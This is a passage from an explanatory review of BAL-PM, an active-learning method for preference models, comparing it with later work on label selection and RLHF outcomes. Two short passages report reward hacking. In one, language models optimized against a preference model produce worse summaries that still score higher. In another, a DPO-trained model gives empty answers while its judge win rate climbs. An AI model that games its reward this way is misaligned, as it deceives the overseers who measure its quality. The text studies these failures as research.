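If a project needs 100,000 labels and each comparison takes the five minutes that Gleave and Irving assumed, a 33% saving is 33,000 labels, or 2,750 hours. That is about 17 months of full-time work for one person, so the claim about months of work holds up, at least in working time. To save $200,000, however, each label would have to cost about $6, or $73 per hour of labeling. Medical or legal experts might charge that much, but general labelers usually don't. At $1 per label, the project would have to be about 600,000 labels to save the same amount.

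The estimate therefore fits a very large project or one that relies on specialists, but it looks too high for a project the size of the Reddit dataset. Stiennon and colleagues reported that their training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that meant 6,000 hours, cutting a third would save 2,000 hours, and each hour would have to cost $100 for the saving to reach $200,000. Specialist projects would benefit most from BAL-PM, but all the evidence comes from summaries that people without special training could judge.

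### Does a better score lead to a better language model?

After preference modeling, the language model usually writes answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning fine-tunes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Melo and colleagues did not fine-tune any language model with the preference models that BAL-PM produced, so their experiments show better predictions of human choices but do not test whether a language model's answers improve.

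They argue that log-likelihood is the right way to measure those predictions. It has a clear advantage over accuracy, the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, because it takes the model's confidence into account. When labelers often disagree, a model that is almost certain about everything is wrong about how people choose. Suppose two models both rank 80% of pairs correctly, but one always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 and the other always gives it 0.99. The first has a log-likelihood of −0.50 and the second −0.93, which is worse than guessing 50% every time.

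Melo and colleagues rely on earlier research and a toy simulation to connect log-likelihood with better language models. The simulation can show that the link makes sense in principle, but it involves no fine-tuning, so it can't reproduce what happens when a language model changes during training and starts to write answers unlike any in the preference data. Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen when they optimized a language model against their preference model. The summaries first got better and then worse, and eventually the preference model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

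Later research gives more reason for caution. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that even a perfectly accurate preference model can be a poor guide for reinforcement learning. Training becomes extremely slow if the preference model gives almost the same reward to all the answers the language model is likely to write. A less accurate preference model that separates those answers more clearly can improve the language model faster. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this. They also proved that the best preference model for one language model may not be the best for another.

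Their criticism of accuracy applies less directly to log-likelihood, which depends on the distance between rewards as well as their order. But developers often rescale rewards before reinforcement learning, as Razin and colleagues did in their experiments. Halving every reward of an overconfident preference model can raise its log-likelihood considerably without changing how it ranks any pair, and rescaling then removes the difference between the halved and original rewards. Part of an improvement in log-likelihood may therefore have no effect on the language model.

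Where a preference model makes its mistakes also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) showed that a wrong reward has little effect if the language model is unlikely to write the answer being rewarded. Some errors even help. If a mediocre answer gets too low a reward, the language model is less likely to keep producing it and more likely to find a better one. Shang and colleagues designed measures that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predicted the trained language model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a benchmark for preference models, correlated negatively with performance.

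The value of a label depends partly on which answers the language model is likely to write during reinforcement learning. BAL-PM's selection rule doesn't use this information, and neither does the test log-likelihood. The pool contains pairs of answers written by people and by models available in 2020, so a preference model could predict choices between them very well and still misjudge the answers of the language model it is supposed to improve.

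## How has the paper been received, and does later research support its approach?

Melo and colleagues posted the BAL-PM paper as a preprint on June 14, 2024, revised it on October 28, and presented it as a poster at NeurIPS on December 13. In the revision, they thank the conference's reviewers and add four appendices on the choice of measure, computing requirements, sensitivity to β and further baselines.

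Later papers such as *From Selection to Generation*, a 2025 survey of active learning with language models, cite BAL-PM as background. A brief search found no papers that use it as a baseline, and none of the experiments described below includes it. Independent evidence on the method is therefore indirect and comes from tests of similar ideas.

### A misreading of the entropy term

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same line of work but describes BAL-PM as combining "entropy (aleatoric uncertainty) and epistemic uncertainty". This confuses two meanings of entropy. In BALD, entropy measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions, whereas BAL-PM's entropy term depends only on where the prompts lie in the feature space. Two equally isolated prompts get the same value even if labelers all agree about one and split evenly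 over the other.

The two readings would lead to opposite methods. A score that rewarded aleatoric uncertainty would select pairs for labeling on which people split evenly, which BALD is meant to avoid. Melo and colleagues tried something close to this by replacing the BALD score with total uncertainty, and got worse results.

The mistake matters because Duan and colleagues also find that the two kinds of uncertainty work best together, which a reader could take as support for BAL-PM. Their experiments concern process reward models, which judge each step of a mathematical solution as right or wrong. They put an ensemble of small output layers, called heads, on one shared language model with 7 billion parameters. They send a solution to another language model, QwQ-32B, for labeling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average prediction is less than 95% confident or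 their predictions have a standard deviation above 0.005.

On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method used half the labels to match the results of training on the whole pool, and it scored 3.3% higher than random selection with the same number of labels. Duan and colleagues picked the two thresholds from a grid of 12 combinations, but most of the other combinations also beat random selection. Using only one of the two criteria gave worse results.

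However, the criterion they call aleatoric doesn't isolate label noise. If one head predicts 0.9 and another 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the step counts as aleatoric, although more than half of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the heads. So the experiment shows that total uncertainty and disagreement complement each other on this task. Total uncertainty is probably less misleading there than in preference modeling, because a proof step is usually either right or wrong, whereas two summaries can be equally good.

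Duan and colleagues' result on ensemble size is more useful for BAL-PM. When they selected by disagreement alone, performance kept improving until they had about 32 heads. Gleave and Irving's uncertainty estimates had also improved with more members, though only modestly. Extra heads or adapters take little compute when they share a language model, so keeping the ensemble small may save little compute and worsen performance.

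### Better uncertainty estimates without an ensemble

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, replace the ensemble with a method called PreferenceEKF. It first trains one small network on a few labeled comparisons, records how the parameters change during training, and finds 200 directions in which they mainly vary. It then keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over positions along those directions and updates it after every label with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. The developer can draw any number of plausible versions of the model from this distribution. Zhou and Biyik drew 100, while their ensemble baseline had five members.

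They tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a virtual robot walk or twirl a pen. A program labeled pairs of short movement clips by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the true reward, and each run was limited to 60 labels. PreferenceEKF predicted the labels at least as well as the ensemble and three other methods, and it ran about five times as fast as the ensemble. Much of the speed comes from the fact that PreferenceEKF learns only from the newest label, while the other methods retrain on all the labels so far.

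Zhou and Biyik's comparison of acquisition policies bears more directly on BAL-PM. InfoGain, which is the same quantity as BALD, was the only policy with which all five methods did at least as well as random sampling. The alternatives were entropy, which amounts to uncertainty sampling, and the variance of the models' predictions. Gleave and Irving tested versions of both in 2022 but not BALD, so part of their negative result may come from the scores they used. BALD did not beat random sampling in Melo and colleagues' Reddit experiment, but they selected 320 pairs at a time. Zhou and Biyik selected one at a time, so no batch could contain duplicates. Their result fits the view that BALD is a sound score but works poorly with large batches.

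The evidence is weaker when people supply the labels, because none of the five methods predicted crowd-sourced preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to annotators wanting different things, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent. BAL-PM also learns one reward for everyone, so it may have the same difficulty when labelers disagree because their tastes differ rather than because they are careless. When Zhou and Biyik trained control policies on the learned rewards, all the active methods led to policies of similar quality, so the advantage in predicting preferences did not produce better policies. They leave open whether their approach works for reward models the size of a large language model.

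### Which pairs are worth comparing?

BAL-PM's entropy term uses only the prompts, so the choice between pairs of completions depends on BALD. Two other projects focus on the pairs. In one of them, *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton argue that a good set of comparisons should explore the representation space and also compare completions whose rewards differ moderately. The exploration has much the same purpose as BAL-PM's entropy term, but the preference for moderate differences is new.

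A simple case shows why moderate differences can help. Suppose two completions differ in a single feature, such as length, and the reward is proportional to that feature. The information that a label gives about the feature's weight is proportional to s² · p(1 − p), where s is the difference in reward and p is the probability that people prefer the completion with the higher reward. This comes to 0.20 for a difference of 1, peaks at 0.44 for a difference of about 2.4, and falls to 0.17 for a difference of 5. A label gives little information when the difference is tiny, because the completions are nearly identical, or when it is huge, because the answer is almost certain in advance.

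With many features the picture changes, because two very different completions can have equal rewards. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favor these near-ties. Their aim is to predict the winner of every pair correctly. For each pair they estimate the difference in reward and put a confidence interval around it. If the whole interval lies above or below zero, the winner is already clear and they don't spend another label on the pair. Otherwise, the score is the amount by which the interval must shrink to exclude zero:

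remaining uncertainty = half the interval's width − |estimated difference|

The following made-up pairs show how this differs from simpler rules.

| Pair | Estimated difference | Half-width | Interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 to 5.00 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 to 1.00 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

A rule based only on the width picks A, although A's winner is clear. Uncertainty sampling picks C because C's estimate is closest to zero, although a label can hardly improve such a precise estimate. Zhao and Jun's method picks B.

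They prove that the gain over width-based rules can be large. In their example, each of d pairs tests a separate feature, and only one pair is hard, because its reward difference ε is small. A width-based rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels because it queries the easy pairs as often as the hard one. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and a difference of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features, which is only roughly true of real preferences.

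BALD can choose a different pair than this rule does. Suppose two models estimate the probability that the first response is preferred as 0.7 and 0.99 for one pair, and as 0.4 and 0.6 for another. BALD scores the first pair at 0.098 nats and the second at only 0.020, so it would label the first. But the models predict the same winner for the first pair and different winners for the second. The better choice depends on what the preference model is for. A developer who needs accurate probabilities, as measured by test log-likelihood, has good reason to find out whether 70% or 99% is right. One who only needs the correct ranking would do better to label the second pair.

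Zhao and Jun tested their rule on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Like Melo and colleagues, they froze the language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and trained only a small part on top. They chose 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives, including random sampling and uncertainty sampling. A method that spread its choices across the feature space, ignoring the labels collected, did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. These results support BAL-PM's general idea of combining coverage with uncertainty.

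An experiment with artificial data also supports it. Of 100 pairs, 40 were hard and differed mainly along one shared direction in the feature space. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on these pairs and learned little about the other directions, so it did far worse than every other method, including random sampling. The entropy term guards against a similar concentration, but only to the extent that it shows up in the distances between prompts.

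Zhao and Jun also tested whether better selection of data to label leads to better answers, which Melo and colleagues did not. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model wrote eight answers and the trained preference model picked one. Two larger reward models then scored the picks. On average, Zhao and Jun's selection rule led to higher-scoring picks than all five alternatives at three labeling budgets, though some confidence intervals for the differences included zero. This tests how well a preference model chooses among existing answers, which is easier than guiding reinforcement learning.

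### A negative result from online training

The strongest evidence against active selection comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studied online Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate preference model. In the online version, the current language model writes new completions at each step, a judge compares some of them, and the language model learns from the result. The judges were other AI models, ranging from a small, weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5.

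Oh and colleagues compared random choice with an active rule that they adapted from one that Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues proposed in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). The rule first keeps the prompts for which the language model's completions have the highest entropy, meaning that it gave each of them a low probability. Among those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. (DPO treats a completion as more rewarding the more its probability has risen since training began.)

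They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with three runs per setting. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's answer after DPO to its answer before DPO. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with GPT-5 judges, the strongest in the study.

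| Task | Trained model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

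Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds when pairs were chosen at random.

Active selection's clearest benefit was preventing some collapses, in which a model learns to score well with the judge but loses its other abilities. In one case, Gemma-2B gave empty answers to all 16 sampled prompts while its win rate rose above 70%. To detect such failures, Oh and colleagues also tested the trained models on seven standard benchmarks. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety-focused judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under random choice and hardly changed under active selection. The spread across the three random-choice runs suggests that only one of them collapsed.

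However, active selection did not protect accuracy reliably. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random choice and in three under active selection. In one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions with the weakest judge, random choice caused no loss. With so few runs, a single collapse can determine which method looks better.

These results provide little evidence about BAL-PM's selection rule. The active policy had no ensemble, so it couldn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and it had no term for diversity across prompts. High entropy in a language model's completions may only mean that a prompt allows many answers, as a request for a poem does. Selecting for large reward differences also favors pairs whose winner the model already predicts confidently, which BALD would tend to score low. Oh and colleagues acknowledge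 that diversity-based and hybrid methods might behave differently.

The setting also differs, because BAL-PM chooses from a fixed pool, whereas online DPO creates new completions at every step. The extra computing time matters when an AI judge answers almost at once, but it matters little with human labelers, because one five-minute comparison takes longer than the 172 seconds that active selection added to a whole cycle. BAL-PM also avoids much of this computation by running its language model only once.

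Oh and colleagues' explanation for their result could still apply to BAL-PM. They suggest that modern language models learn so much in pretraining that they need only a little steering, which a random sample can provide. If so, the benefit of carefully choosing which examples to label should shrink as models improve. In Melo and colleagues' experiments, however, BAL-PM saved about as many labels with the largest models as with the smaller one. But those experiments measured how well a preference model predicts human choices, and there may be more room for improvement there than in training the language model itself.
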